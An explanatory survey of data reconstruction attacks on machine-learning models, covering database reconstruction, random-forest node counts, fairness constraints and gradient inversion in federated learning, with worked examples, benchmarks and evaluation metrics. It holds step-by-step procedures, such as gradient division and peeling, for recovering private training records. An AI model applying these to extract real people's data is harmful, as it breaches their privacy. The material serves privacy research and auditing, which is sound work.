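# Data reconstruction attacks that use gradients, stationary points or fairness constraints

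## What is reconstructed, what the attacker holds and how success is measured

A data reconstruction attack is an attempt to recover a machine-learning model's training records, or one private column of them, from what the learning process releases. The release may be the finished model, its answers to queries, or the messages that computers exchange during training. Organisations that cannot publish their data, such as hospitals and banks, often share models or intermediate updates on the assumption that a long list of numbers without names cannot identify anyone. Reconstruction attacks test that assumption. Some need only the trained model, while others also need auxiliary information, meaning anything the attacker knows besides the final model's parameters or predictions, such as a gradient seen during training, that training had converged, or that the model meets a fairness condition.

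### Training, gradients and stationary points

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. In a neural network most of them are connection weights. A loss function L measures how far the model's prediction for a record lies from the correct label, and training looks for a θ that makes the average loss small. The usual method is gradient descent. At each step the training program computes the gradient ∇L, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and moves θ a short way in the opposite direction:

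θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η scales each step. When the gradient is zero, the steps stop and θ has reached a stationary point. In a training problem with constraints, a stationary point is a θ that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are the first-order optimality conditions for such problems.

A model with one parameter shows how much the final parameter and a gradient can reveal about a private training record. The model predicts θx for an input x, and its only training record is x = 2 with label y = 6. With the loss ½(θx − y)², the gradient is (θx − y)x. Training starts at θ = 0, where the gradient is −12. A learning rate of 0.1 takes θ to 1.2, then to 1.92, and eventually close to 3. An attacker who sees the final value and knows that training had converged can conclude that y = 3x. Infinitely many records satisfy this equation, including (1, 3) and (5,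 15) as well as (2, 6). An attacker who also saw the first gradient knows that xy = 12, and the two equations together leave only (2, 6) and (−2, −6).

In federated learning, each client, such as a phone or a hospital, keeps its data, computes a gradient or a set of updated parameters, and sends the result over a network to a server. The server averages the clients' contributions and returns a new model. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that practitioners often treat these updates as privacy-preserving substitutes for the raw data.

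### Membership, attributes and access

Reconstruction is closely related to membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a systematisation of ten reconstruction attacks on image models, calls membership inference a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem. A perfect reconstruction of the training set would settle membership for every record. To reconstruct the set from membership tests, an attacker would have to run an error-free test on every possible combination of pixels.

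*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) defines attribute inference as an attack in which someone who knows some attributes of a training record and has access to the model infers a missing attribute. An attacker who does this for everyone in the training set has recovered a private column, so attribute inference is close to reconstruction.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the predictions, perhaps with confidence scores. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the parameters. These definitions vary between tests. Wen and colleagues, for example, count even the gradient of a target record as white-box access, although an attacker can't compute that gradient from a published model without already having the record.

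### One secret bit per person

The subject began with databases. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied an agency that answers only aggregate questions and adds some error to each answer. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, restate the result for a table in which person i has some identifying information zᵢ and one secret bit bᵢ. The attacker knows every z and none of the bits. Each query picks a property φ, equal to 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else, and asks how many people with that property have a secret bit of 1:

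answer = φ(z₁)b₁ + … + φ(zₙ)bₙ + error

No query can name a person. Suppose the attacker asks every possible query of this kind about 100 people, and each answer is off by at most 5. The attacker then keeps the first list of 100 bits they find that agrees with every answer to within 5.

At least 80 of the 100 bits in that list are right. If the list had a 0 for 11 people whose true bit is 1, the query that counted exactly those 11 people's bits would have a true count of 11, while the count from the list would be 0. No answer is within 5 of both counts, so the list has at most 10 mistakes of this kind and, by the same argument, at most 10 of the opposite kind. In general, if each answer has an error of at most αn, at most 4αn bits are wrong.

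This attack needs 2ⁿ queries, so it is practical only for tiny tables. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only a number of random queries proportional to n. The attacker lets each unknown bit take any value between 0 and 1, uses linear programming (a fast method for problems with linear constraints) to find values that fit the answers, and rounds each one to 0 or 1. This attack requires more accurate answers than the first. The error must stay well below √n, which is 10 people in a table of 100 and 1,000 people in a table of a million. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes simulations in which the mean accuracy for 100 people passed 0.95 at 1,150 queries and 0.99 at 2,050. Random guessing would average 0.5. A laptop solved each linear program in under four seconds.

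### Differential privacy

Blocking reconstruction is not enough to protect people. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agency that answers every query from the same random half of its records. No attacker can reconstruct the bits in the other half, but the answers can still expose everyone in the chosen half.

Differential privacy, which grew directly out of this work, asks for more. The intuition, in Microsoft's *Database Privacy*, is that a system should behave in essentially the same way whether or not any one individual takes part. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

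P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most 1.11. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 8 it is almost 3,000, so the label "differentially private" means little without the value of ε. A common relaxation adds a small allowance δ to this bound. The definition covers every attack, known or future, and limits how accurately anyone can reconstruct a record.

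### Three kinds of auxiliary information

*Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) groups the attacks that need more than a trained model by the extra knowledge they use. Some use intermediate gradients or updates from federated training or from online learning, where an operator keeps updating a model as new data arrive. Some use the stationary point that gradient descent reached. The rest use information about the model's fairness.

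The stationary-point attack differs from the others in this list because it reads only the final weights. Wen and colleagues, who include the 2022 version by Haim and colleagues among their ten, classify it by access in the same cell as a much simpler attack that adjusts an image until the model confidently assigns it to a class. Both need white-box access and no data, but they differ in what the attacker knows about how the weights were trained. Haim and colleagues' attack assumes a particular type of network, two classes, and training by gradient descent with very small steps. Under those assumptions, the final parameters are a weighted sum of the network's derivatives at the training points, which gives the attacker an equation to try to solve. A publisher who releases the weights with an accurate description of the training recipe therefore provides everything the attack needs, even if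 the gradients stay secret.

Fairness information needs some definitions. Write a for a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race by which an auditor measures fairness, y for the true outcome, and ŷ for the model's prediction, with 1 as the favourable value. Group fairness compares prediction rates between groups. Vidal and Ferry name three criteria, which for two groups take this form:

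- Statistical parity: P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1)
- Equal opportunity: P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a = 1)
- Equalized odds: P(ŷ = 1 | y = v, a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = v, a = 1) for both v = 0 and v = 1

Models rarely meet these criteria exactly, so in practice a developer requires the difference between the two sides to be at most a fairness tolerance τ. A model can also meet some of the criteria and fail others. For example, a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants, of whom 60 men and 30 women would repay. Its model approves 48 of those men and 24 of those women, which is 80% of each group. Among the applicants who would default, it approves 12 of 40 men and 21 of 70 women, which is 30% of each group. The model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly, but not statistical parity, because it approves 60% of all the men and 45% of all the women, a gap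 of 0.15.

An attacker who is missing the column a can use a public statement that the gap is at most τ to constrain that column.

### Random forests, where the model is enough

With random forests, the published model alone can be enough to reconstruct almost all the training data. A decision tree sorts records by yes-or-no questions about their attributes until each record reaches a leaf, and a forest combines the votes of many trees. Scikit-learn, a popular Python library, stores in every node the number of training records of each class that passed through it. Ferry and colleagues used these counts and the structure of the trees for their reconstruction, along with the range of values each attribute can take.

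The introductory example from Ferry and colleagues has four records with four binary attributes, f₁ to f₄, and a class. One path in the first tree shows that both records of class 0 have f₂ = 0 and f₃ = 0, which settles four entries of the table. The second tree shows that one record of class 1 has f₂ = 0 and the other has f₂ = 1. Such counts show how many records meet a condition but not which ones, so the hard part is linking the records across trees. Ferry and colleagues gave this problem to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver assigns each unknown record to a leaf in each tree so that the leaf totals match the published counts and each record satisfies the conditions along its path.

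Tests of the attack used 100 records at a time from three datasets, which cover criminal recidivism (COMPAS), census income and credit-card default. When every tree was trained on all the records, the attack reconstructed the data without error from the deepest forests. For a COMPAS forest with the library's default size and depth, this took under two minutes on average. In a larger test on COMPAS, the attack reconstructed 1,500 records without error in about two hours.

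By default, however, scikit-learn uses bagging, in which each tree trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, so a record may appear several times in one tree's sample and not at all in another's. With bagging, the attack recovered about 90–95% of the data. That figure excludes runs in which the solver found no solution in time, as happened in four out of five runs for the largest forests on the credit data. Ferry and colleagues traced the remaining error to uncertainty about how often each tree had used each record, because the error fell nearly to zero when they supplied good estimates.

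Bagging provides a weak form of differential privacy, which protects each row of a table but not patterns that run down a whole column. In a side experiment, giving the attacker some complete records barely helped it reconstruct the others, while giving it some columns helped a good deal with the remaining columns. This limitation matters for any attack on a protected attribute.

### Does one dataset fit?

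In all of these attacks, the attacker knows conditions that relate the unknown data to what was released, and searches for a dataset that satisfies them.

| What the attacker sees | What is unknown | What a candidate must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts from a database | One secret bit per person | Each recomputed count lies within the error bound |
| A random forest with its node counts | All records, and how often each tree used them | The records reproduce every count |
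| A gradient g at known parameters θ | The inputs and labels behind it | Their gradient at θ equals g |
| The final weights of a converged network | Training inputs, and the weight of each in the optimality conditions | The conditions hold at those weights |
| Predictions, and a fairness tolerance τ | The protected attribute of each person | The gap between groups is at most τ |

Vidal and Ferry describe this as a question of identifiability: privacy is preserved only if many datasets fit the attacker's information, or if the datasets that fit have nothing revealing in common. An attack therefore has to do more than find one dataset that fits. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) raises this objection to Dinur and Nissim's framework, since many databases can be compatible with the same published statistics. The same problem arises with neural networks, because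 very different training sets can satisfy the same stationarity conditions.

A fairness constraint can rule out some reconstructions without identifying the correct one. In a small example, six people apply for a loan and three get a favourable prediction. The attacker knows the predictions and knows that two of the six are women, which leaves 15 possible pairs. If the lender then states that the model satisfies statistical parity, one woman must be among the three successful applicants and the other among the three unsuccessful ones, so 9 pairs remain. Any tolerance below 0.75 leaves the same 9, because putting both women on one side produces a gap of 0.75 between women's and men's rates of favourable predictions. The attacker still cannot name either woman, though someone with prior reasons to suspect a particular pair might now be able to.

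### Measuring a reconstruction

For images, the simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. Papers often convert it to a peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE) decibels, where M is the largest possible pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.08 gives 11 decibels. This is a poor reconstruction, and roughly what Wen and colleagues measured for an early gradient attack on photographs of faces. Both scores penalize small shifts or changes in brightness that a viewer would hardly notice. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is meant to match perception more closely. It compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

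The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the whole set of reconstructed images with the set of real ones. A standard image network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean and spread of those features in the two sets. A lower score means the two sets are more similar. A set of realistic new faces can score well without containing any training image, so a low FID alone is weak evidence of a privacy breach.

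In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, none of the ten attacks reconstructed its target dataset exactly, and the quality scores often conflicted. On 20,000 face images, one of the simpler attacks had a better FID than another (337 against 370, where lower is better) but a much worse SSIM (0.023 against 0.346, where higher is better). For an attack that generates faces with a neural network, the FID improved from 117 to 93 as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. But when the researchers asked the language model GPT-4o to pick the reconstruction closest to the original, it chose the one from the smallest training set in 34% of queries and the one from the largest in 5%.

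Computing distances for individual records requires matching each reconstruction to a training record. Wen and colleagues match each one to its nearest training record and average the distances. An attack that outputs 1,000 copies of one real photograph would have an average distance of zero, so they also report coverage, the share of training records that are the nearest neighbour of at least one reconstruction. Coverage would be tiny for such an attack. It also depends on the distance measure. For the stationary-point attack on 20,000 faces, coverage was 24% under SSIM and 0.6% under pixel error. Ferry and colleagues instead use a one-to-one assignment that minimises the total distance, so no training record can be matched twice. When part of each record is public, they match on all the attributes and count errors only on the unknown ones. Matching on the unknown attributes alone would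 overstate the attack's success, because it would reward correct values assigned to the wrong people.

Another way to overstate an attack's success is to generate far more candidates than there are training records and keep only those closest to the real data. A real attacker could not make that selection. Wen and colleagues allow extra candidates only if the attacker can narrow them down without seeing the target.

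The fraction of records recovered is easier to interpret, provided the report also gives the threshold for counting a record as recovered. For secret bits, the conventional cutoff is 90%. Lecture notes from UC Santa Barbara, following Dinur and Nissim, call a mechanism blatantly non-private if an attacker can reliably get at least that share of the entries right. By the 4αn bound, the exponential attack reaches 90% once the answers are accurate to within 2.5%.

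For a protected attribute, plain accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people belong to group A and 100 to group B. Guessing A for everyone gives 90% accuracy but reveals nothing about who belongs to which group. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates within each group. Here those rates are 100% and 0%, so balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing by coin toss. An attack that classifies 80% of group A and 70% of group B correctly does reveal something about membership, and its balanced accuracy is higher, at 75%, even though its plain accuracy is only 79%.

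### Baselines, and whether attribute inference is only imputation

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of an attack on a table of professions that guesses people's sex with 98% accuracy. The attack targets construction workers, 98% of whom are men, and guesses "male" every time, so the attacker would have done as well without the table.

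Balanced accuracy does not solve this, because someone who guesses male for construction workers and female for nurses will beat 50% using only public labour statistics. Every score needs to be compared with that of a guesser who has the same known attributes and public data but no access to the release. The choice of that guesser can reverse a conclusion. Francis and Wagner revisit a 2014 study in which Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model for dosing the drug warfarin. The attack gained 22% over a baseline that used only the overall frequency of the hidden attribute, but 3% over the same attack run on patients outside the training set.

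Jayaraman and Evans argued more generally that most of the apparent leakage in published black-box attacks came from knowledge about the population. They compared the attacks with imputation, which statisticians use to fill gaps in survey data by predicting a missing value from the known ones and from how attributes are related in the population. The tests used a census dataset and a hospital dataset, with two protected attributes in each. In three of the four settings, always guessing the most common value did better than three of the attacks. For race in the census data, that guess was right 78% of the time, imputation reached 82%, and the best attack, which had imputation built into it, reached 83%.

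Their own white-box attack, which reads the activity of individual neurons, can do much better than imputation. Both methods had to list the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 records from the same population to learn from, imputation got 62 right and the white-box attack got 64. With only 50 records, imputation got 24 right and the white-box attack got 50. So the imputation argument is strong against black-box attacks by people who already know the population well, but much weaker when the model is the attacker's best source of information about that population.

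By contrast, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, built training sets in which the hidden attribute was increasingly correlated with the model's output. Attacks that queried the model improved as the correlation grew, while imputation, which learnt from data without the stronger correlation, did not. The design put imputation at a disadvantage, but a slight mismatch between an attacker's auxiliary data and the training data is realistic, and perhaps usual.

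Part of this disagreement is about the purpose of the baseline. Comparing an attack with a guesser that has only public data measures how much the release adds to an attacker's knowledge, including knowledge of population patterns. Comparing it with the same attack on people outside the training set measures how much worse off individuals are for having contributed their data. A release can do badly on the first comparison and well on the second, so a careful test reports both. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), which uses synthetic data, shows a simple way to build a reference guesser. It hides each attribute in turn and predicts it with two nearest-neighbour classifiers, one trained on the synthetic records and the other on separate auxiliary records that the attacker never sees. For reconstructions of whole records, which also need a baseline, Ferry and colleagues used random guesses that respected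 the format of the data. This is a weak baseline because it ignores how common each value is, and a guesser that used population frequencies would probably come closer to their 90–95%.

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns the 2010 US census. Francis is a party to it and gives his side in a paper with Wagner. In 2019 John Abowd of the Census Bureau reported that an attack on the published tables had correctly reconstructed the records of 46% of the population. Ruggles and Van Riper replied in 2021 that assigning attributes at random from national statistics gave similar results. In 2022 Francis showed that guessing the majority race or ethnicity of each census block beat the Bureau's figures for inferring that attribute. The Bureau's revised analysis of 2023 covered only people outside the majority in their block and compared the attack with random guesses from the mix of minorities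 there. In this analysis, the attack could predict race or ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population.

In a country of 309 million, 0.3% is more than 900,000 people, and an average over everyone would have hidden that group entirely. To avoid this, Francis and Wagner rank an attack's guesses by confidence and measure precision at several cut-offs, for both the attack and the baseline. Using this method and a stronger baseline, they classified as risky more than a quarter of the attacks in their experiments that the older method had rated as safe.

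## Reading training inputs directly from a layer's gradient

In some networks, an attacker who sees a gradient can recover a training input exactly with a single division. The method applies to fully connected layers, where each neuron multiplies every input value by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a parameter called the bias. The whole layer computes z = Wx + b, where each row of W contains one neuron's weights. An activation function then turns z into the layer's output.

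### One example

Take one neuron and one training example x. The neuron's error signal e is the derivative of the loss with respect to its input sum z. Raising the first weight by a small amount raises z by x₁ times that amount, while raising the bias by a small amount raises z by exactly that amount. By the chain rule, the neuron's two gradients are

∂L/∂w = e·x and ∂L/∂b = e

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input x. For x = (2, −1, 3) and e = 0.5, the client sends the weight gradient (1, −0.5, 1.5) and the bias gradient 0.5. Dividing each entry of the weight gradient by 0.5 gives (2, −1, 3).

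The attacker can recover x from the gradients of a single neuron with a nonzero error signal, without knowing the weights, the label or the loss function. If the layer has no biases, the weight gradient still gives x up to an unknown scale factor.

Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, pointed out that shared gradients can leak local data to an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but studies what it receives. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, credit them as the first to show how to recover data from single neurons and linear layers. Boenisch and colleagues explain the leak by comparison with the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that corrects a mistake by adding the misclassified input to the weights. Modern training does much the same, scaling the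 input by e.

The division returns the attacked layer's input, which is the original record only if that layer is the first in the model. In a text model, an embedding layer usually comes before the attacked layer and replaces each word with a list of numbers. An attacker who recovers those lists can look them up in the model's embedding table to find the words.

### What a batch does to the quotient

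Clients usually compute one gradient for a batch of examples. Each neuron's weight gradient is then the average of e·x over the batch, and its bias gradient is the average of e. The batch size cancels when the weight gradient is divided by the bias gradient, so the worked examples here use sums.

A second input x′ = (0, 4, 1) with error signal e′ = 0.25 changes the weight gradient to (1, −0.5, 1.5) + (0, 1, 0.25) = (1, 0.5, 1.75) and the bias gradient to 0.75. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (1.33, 0.67, 2.33), an average of the two inputs with weights 2/3 and 1/3. This matches neither input, but it could easily be mistaken for a real record.

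Error signals can also have opposite signs. With e′ = −0.25, the weights are 2 and −1, and the quotient is (4, −6, 5). This mixture lies outside the range between the two inputs, so an attacker who knows the permitted range of each value can often reject it.

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z is negative, a small change in it has no effect on the loss, so e is zero and the example adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. Suppose a second neuron is inactive for x and active for x′, where its error signal is −0.2. Its weight gradient is (0, −0.8, −0.2) and its bias gradient is −0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0, 4, 1), which is exactly x′, even though the batch also contained x.

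Boenisch and colleagues measured how often this happens by chance. They computed gradients for batches of 100 examples in networks with ordinary random weights and 1,000 neurons in the attacked layer. The server only observed the gradients. Division alone recovered, without error, about 5% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, 26% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and 22% of the images from ImageNet. For film reviews, it recovered 25% of a batch of 100 and 90% of a batch of 20.

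Anyone who has the true batch can repeat this test in a few lines of code by dividing every neuron's gradients and counting the distinct examples among the quotients. Counting the neurons that isolate an example is less informative, because many of them may isolate the same one. In the ImageNet test, 4.4% of the active neurons isolated a single image.

### Neuron exclusivity

In *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define an exclusively activated neuron as one that is active for only one example in a batch. They proved that an attacker can reconstruct the whole batch, within an error bound, if every example has at least two such neurons in the last ReLU layer and at least one in each earlier ReLU layer.

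Their algorithm starts at the output, where exclusive neurons in the last ReLU layer produce repeated ratios in the gradient. From these ratios, the attacker can find each example's label and the relative sizes of its error signals at the outputs. The attacker then works back through the network, using one exclusive neuron per example in each layer to find which neurons in the layer before were active for that example. Once the attacker knows all these on-off patterns, the relation between inputs and gradient is linear, and a standard solver can find the inputs.

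In a network with 512 hidden neurons, the attack identified every label in batches of eight that met the condition. The average PSNR was 48 decibels on CIFAR-10 and 35 on photographs of faces, but only 20 on retina scans. On CIFAR-10, the better of two search-based attacks reached 12.5. The condition is fairly common in wide networks. With 1,000 neurons, more than 60% of random batches of eight retina scans met it. Pan and colleagues also report a PSNR of 35 for batches of 128 faces, but they first altered the images slightly so that every example had its exclusive neurons. A large batch therefore does not by itself prevent the attack, but the test did not measure how often unaltered batches of that size would be vulnerable.

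Conversely, they proved that infinitely many different batches produce exactly the same gradient when no example has an exclusive neuron in the first layer, the batch has more examples than the layer has neurons, and the layer has fewer neurons than the input has values.

The two inputs above show why. If the first layer is one neuron with weights (1, 1, 1), the rest of the network receives only the sum of each input's values. The attacker observes the weight gradient (1, 0.5, 1.75). Replacing x with (3, −2, 3) and x′ with (−2, 6, 1) keeps the sums at 4 and 5, so the predictions and error signals stay the same. The weight gradient is 0.5·(3, −2, 3) + 0.25·(−2, 6, 1), which is again (1, 0.5, 1.75). Any multiple of this change also leaves the gradient the same, so no attacker can tell from the gradient alone which pair was in the batch.

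Pan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on eight medical images and a first layer of seven neurons. They changed the images beyond recognition while the gradient stayed the same to within 10⁻⁸. But first layers usually have hundreds of neurons, so the theorem protects few small batches. Pan and colleagues left open how much an attacker can recover from the wide range of batches between the two results, in which only some examples have exclusive neurons.

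### Convolutional layers

Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Each weight's gradient therefore sums contributions from every position and every example. Pan and colleagues explain that the attacker can no longer use the zeros in the gradient to tell which neurons were active, and that the gradient may supply too few equations to determine the image.

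Exact methods can still work for one image at a time. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 attack by Zhu and Blaschko that recovers a single input to a convolutional network recursively, working back through the layers.

Pan and colleagues attack batches in two stages. Most image classifiers end in fully connected layers, so the attacker first recovers the input to those layers, a list of features, for each example. The attacker then adjusts an image until the convolutional layers produce the same features. With batches of eight, this gave a PSNR of 28 decibels for skin-lesion images in VGG-13, but only 13 for ImageNet photographs in AlexNet, an older network. The first stage is exact in principle, but the second is approximate, and the loss of quality depends on how much detail the convolutional layers discard.

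### Narrowing the search to a subspace

Mixtures can help an attacker even when no neuron isolates an example. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) proves that each quotient is an affine combination of the layer's inputs, which is a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 and may be negative. For a batch of two, every quotient therefore lies on the straight line through the two inputs. Both mixtures above, (1.33, 0.67, 2.33) and (4, −6, 5), are on the line through (2, −1, 3) and (0, 4, 1). An attacker who sees two different quotients can work out the line, but not which two points on it are the inputs.

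For a batch of B examples, the line becomes a flat space with B − 1 dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but once the attacker has found the space that contains a batch of 16 images, 15 coordinates are enough to describe each image. The attacker still has to find those coordinates by gradient matching.

Bouros and Liavas estimate the space from all the neurons, giving less influence to quotients whose bias gradient is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies errors. They do the same for every fully connected layer and penalise candidate images whose activations lie outside the estimated spaces. One version penalises images outside the first layer's space, and another doesn't allow them.

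They scored the results with LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference based on the features of a trained image network, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10 batches of 64, in a network with ReLU, the more flexible version scored 0.21, compared with 0.29 for the best earlier attack in the comparison, which separates the mixtures by statistical means. At 256 images, the two attacks were about equal, scoring 0.59 and 0.58. On the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet, the subspace attack did much worse than the earlier one at batch sizes of 32 and above, because at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few to determine a space for the batch. With LeakyReLU, an activation function that never switches a neuron off completely, the subspace attack was clearly better at every batch size up to 256.

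An attacker can usually work out the batch size from a noiseless gradient, because the batch size equals the number of linearly independent rows in the weight gradient, provided the layer is large enough. Overestimating the batch size does little harm. For a batch of 16, reconstructing 32 images improved the score from 0.16 to 0.03 (lower is better), mainly because duplicates filled the extra slots. Part of that gain comes from scoring only the 16 outputs closest to the true images.

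### Peeling a batch apart

A flat boundary separates the inputs that activate a neuron from those that don't, so a neuron can isolate an example only if such a boundary can separate it from the rest of the batch. If each input were a single number, such as an age, only the youngest and oldest people in the batch could be isolated. This limit is especially restrictive for tables with few columns.

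Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, get around the limit by removing each recovered example's contribution from the gradient and dividing again. This can recover more examples because one that was in the middle of the batch may be at the edge once others are removed.

The procedure comes from Luby transform codes, which are erasure codes that let a receiver rebuild a message when some of the transmitted pieces are lost. The sender makes each piece by combining a random selection of message bits. The receiver finds a piece that contains a single bit, removes that bit from the other pieces, and then looks for pieces with only one unknown bit left. In the attack, the examples correspond to the message bits and the neurons correspond to the pieces.

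1. The attacker divides every neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient and merges identical results. Each distinct quotient is a candidate.
2. The attacker runs each candidate through a copy of the model and computes, for every possible label, the error signal it would have at the neurons that produced it. If one label reproduces the observed bias gradients, the attacker accepts the candidate together with that label. A mixture fails because its error signals come from several examples.
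3. The attacker computes the gradient of the accepted examples, scaled for the original batch size, and subtracts it from the observed gradient.
4. The attacker repeats these steps with the remaining gradient until no new candidate passes.

The attacker needs only two rounds for the two-input batch. Neuron A is active for both inputs, and neuron B is active only for x′. Neuron B yields the candidate (0, 4, 1) and has an observed bias gradient of −0.2. Suppose the model has two classes and gives this candidate probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to each class score is the predicted probability, minus 1 for the true class. If neuron B feeds the two class scores with weights of 1 and 0, its error signal would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 under label 1 and 0.8 under label 2. Only label 1 matches the observed gradient, so the attacker accepts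 x′ with that label.

Neuron A connects to the class scores with weights of 0 and 1.25, so under label 1 the error signal of x′ at A is 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25. The attacker subtracts 0.25·(0, 4, 1) from A's weight gradient and 0.25 from its bias gradient. Dividing the remaining weight gradient, (1, −0.5, 1.5), by the remaining bias gradient, 0.5, gives x = (2, −1, 3).

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. The following rates are for a server that only observes a single gradient.

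| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96% | 88% | 27% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 99% | 67% | 22% |
| HARUS (phone sensor table) | 100% | 48% | 12% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67% | 2% | 0.5% |
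| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48% | 2% | 0.2% |

The steep drops are typical of peeling. The process can continue through the whole batch as long as each subtraction isolates at least one more example, but it stops when every remaining neuron mixes two or more unknown examples. In one batch of 256 images, five rounds removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3, and the other 195 stayed mixed.

The attack recovers unusual images first, in this case those darker than the rest, because they activate neurons that few other images activate. People with atypical records can therefore face a high risk even when the average recovery rate is low. A tester should repeat the attack on many random batches and report how often it recovers each record, as well as the overall rate.

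For comparison, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi say that SPEAR++, an earlier exact attack by an observing server, can recover at most about 65 examples at the same layer width. SPEAR++ and its predecessor SPEAR factor the weight gradient into a matrix of error signals and a matrix of inputs. Many such factorizations are possible, so the attacks look for the one whose error signals contain the zeros that ReLU causes. Diana and colleagues say the two attacks work on batches of up to 200 examples, but that the batch must be smaller than the number of input values, which rules out many tabular datasets.

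Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's abstract refers to an honestly trained network, but they tested peeling with random initial weights, so their figures apply only to the first round of training. A simpler test by Boenisch and colleagues suggests that the leak persists as training continues. Over 30 passes through the training data, the share of examples that division alone recovered rose from 5% to 17% on MNIST and from 23% to 27% on CIFAR-10. Peeling also requires a fully connected first layer with ReLU and an exact gradient from a single training step, conditions that many real deployments don't meet.

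### Certifying a recovery without the true data

An attacker can see when a recovered photograph is blurred, but can't see the same kind of error in a row of numbers. An even mixture of a 30-year-old who works 20 hours a week and a 50-year-old who works 40 is a 40-year-old who works 30, which looks like a plausible record. Researchers can compare reconstructions with the true records, but an attacker can't. A batch in which half the reconstructions are correct is therefore much less useful to an attacker, who can't tell which half that is.

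The label test in peeling solves this problem for a server that only observes, and Diana and colleagues solve it for a malicious server, which chooses the weights it sends to the client. In their attack, the server divides the input space into slices and computes a weighted sum of the records in each slice. In the next round, it sends new weights, divides a slice more finely, and compares the new sums with that slice's old sum.

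Suppose a slice contains only x = (2, −1, 3). One round might give 0.5·x = (1, −0.5, 1.5). The next round uses different weights, so the error signal changes and the result might be 0.4·x = (0.8, −0.4, 1.2), which is proportional to the first. If x′ = (0, 4, 1) is also in the slice, the first round might give 0.5·x + 0.25·x′ = (1, 0.5, 1.75) and the next 0.4·x + 0.3·x′ = (0.8, 0.8, 1.5). These are not proportional, because the error signals for x and x′ changed by different factors.

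The general test checks whether the old sum is a combination of the sums from the finer slices. If it is, each nonempty finer slice contains exactly one record, which the server can recover by division. If not, the server has to cut further. Diana and colleagues prove that the test gives a wrong answer with probability zero, provided the records in the slice are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and the server draws some of the weights at random in each round.

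In an experiment with census income data, one client computed its gradient over 2,048 records at once. The attack recovered all of them within 11 rounds, with no false records, and had certified them all by round 12. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers needed 20 rounds, even with one parameter set to its best possible value, which a real attacker would not know. After four rounds, it had found almost 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

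Diana and colleagues' attack also recovers the value the model was learning to predict, such as a person's income. It needs the same client to compute gradients on the same records in every round, which is more realistic for a hospital that takes part throughout training than for a phone that joins once. Both this certificate and the label test rely on numbers agreeing almost exactly, so noise in the gradient would make them less reliable.

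### Servers that choose the weights

In ordinary training, it is a matter of chance which neurons are active for only one example. In federated learning, however, the server sends out the model, whose weights and biases determine which inputs activate which neurons. A malicious server can therefore choose weights and biases that make each neuron active for only a few inputs, with different inputs activating different neurons. The client runs the normal training code, and many more examples can be read individually from the gradient it returns. But if a neuron is so selective that no input activates it, its gradient is zero and reveals nothing.

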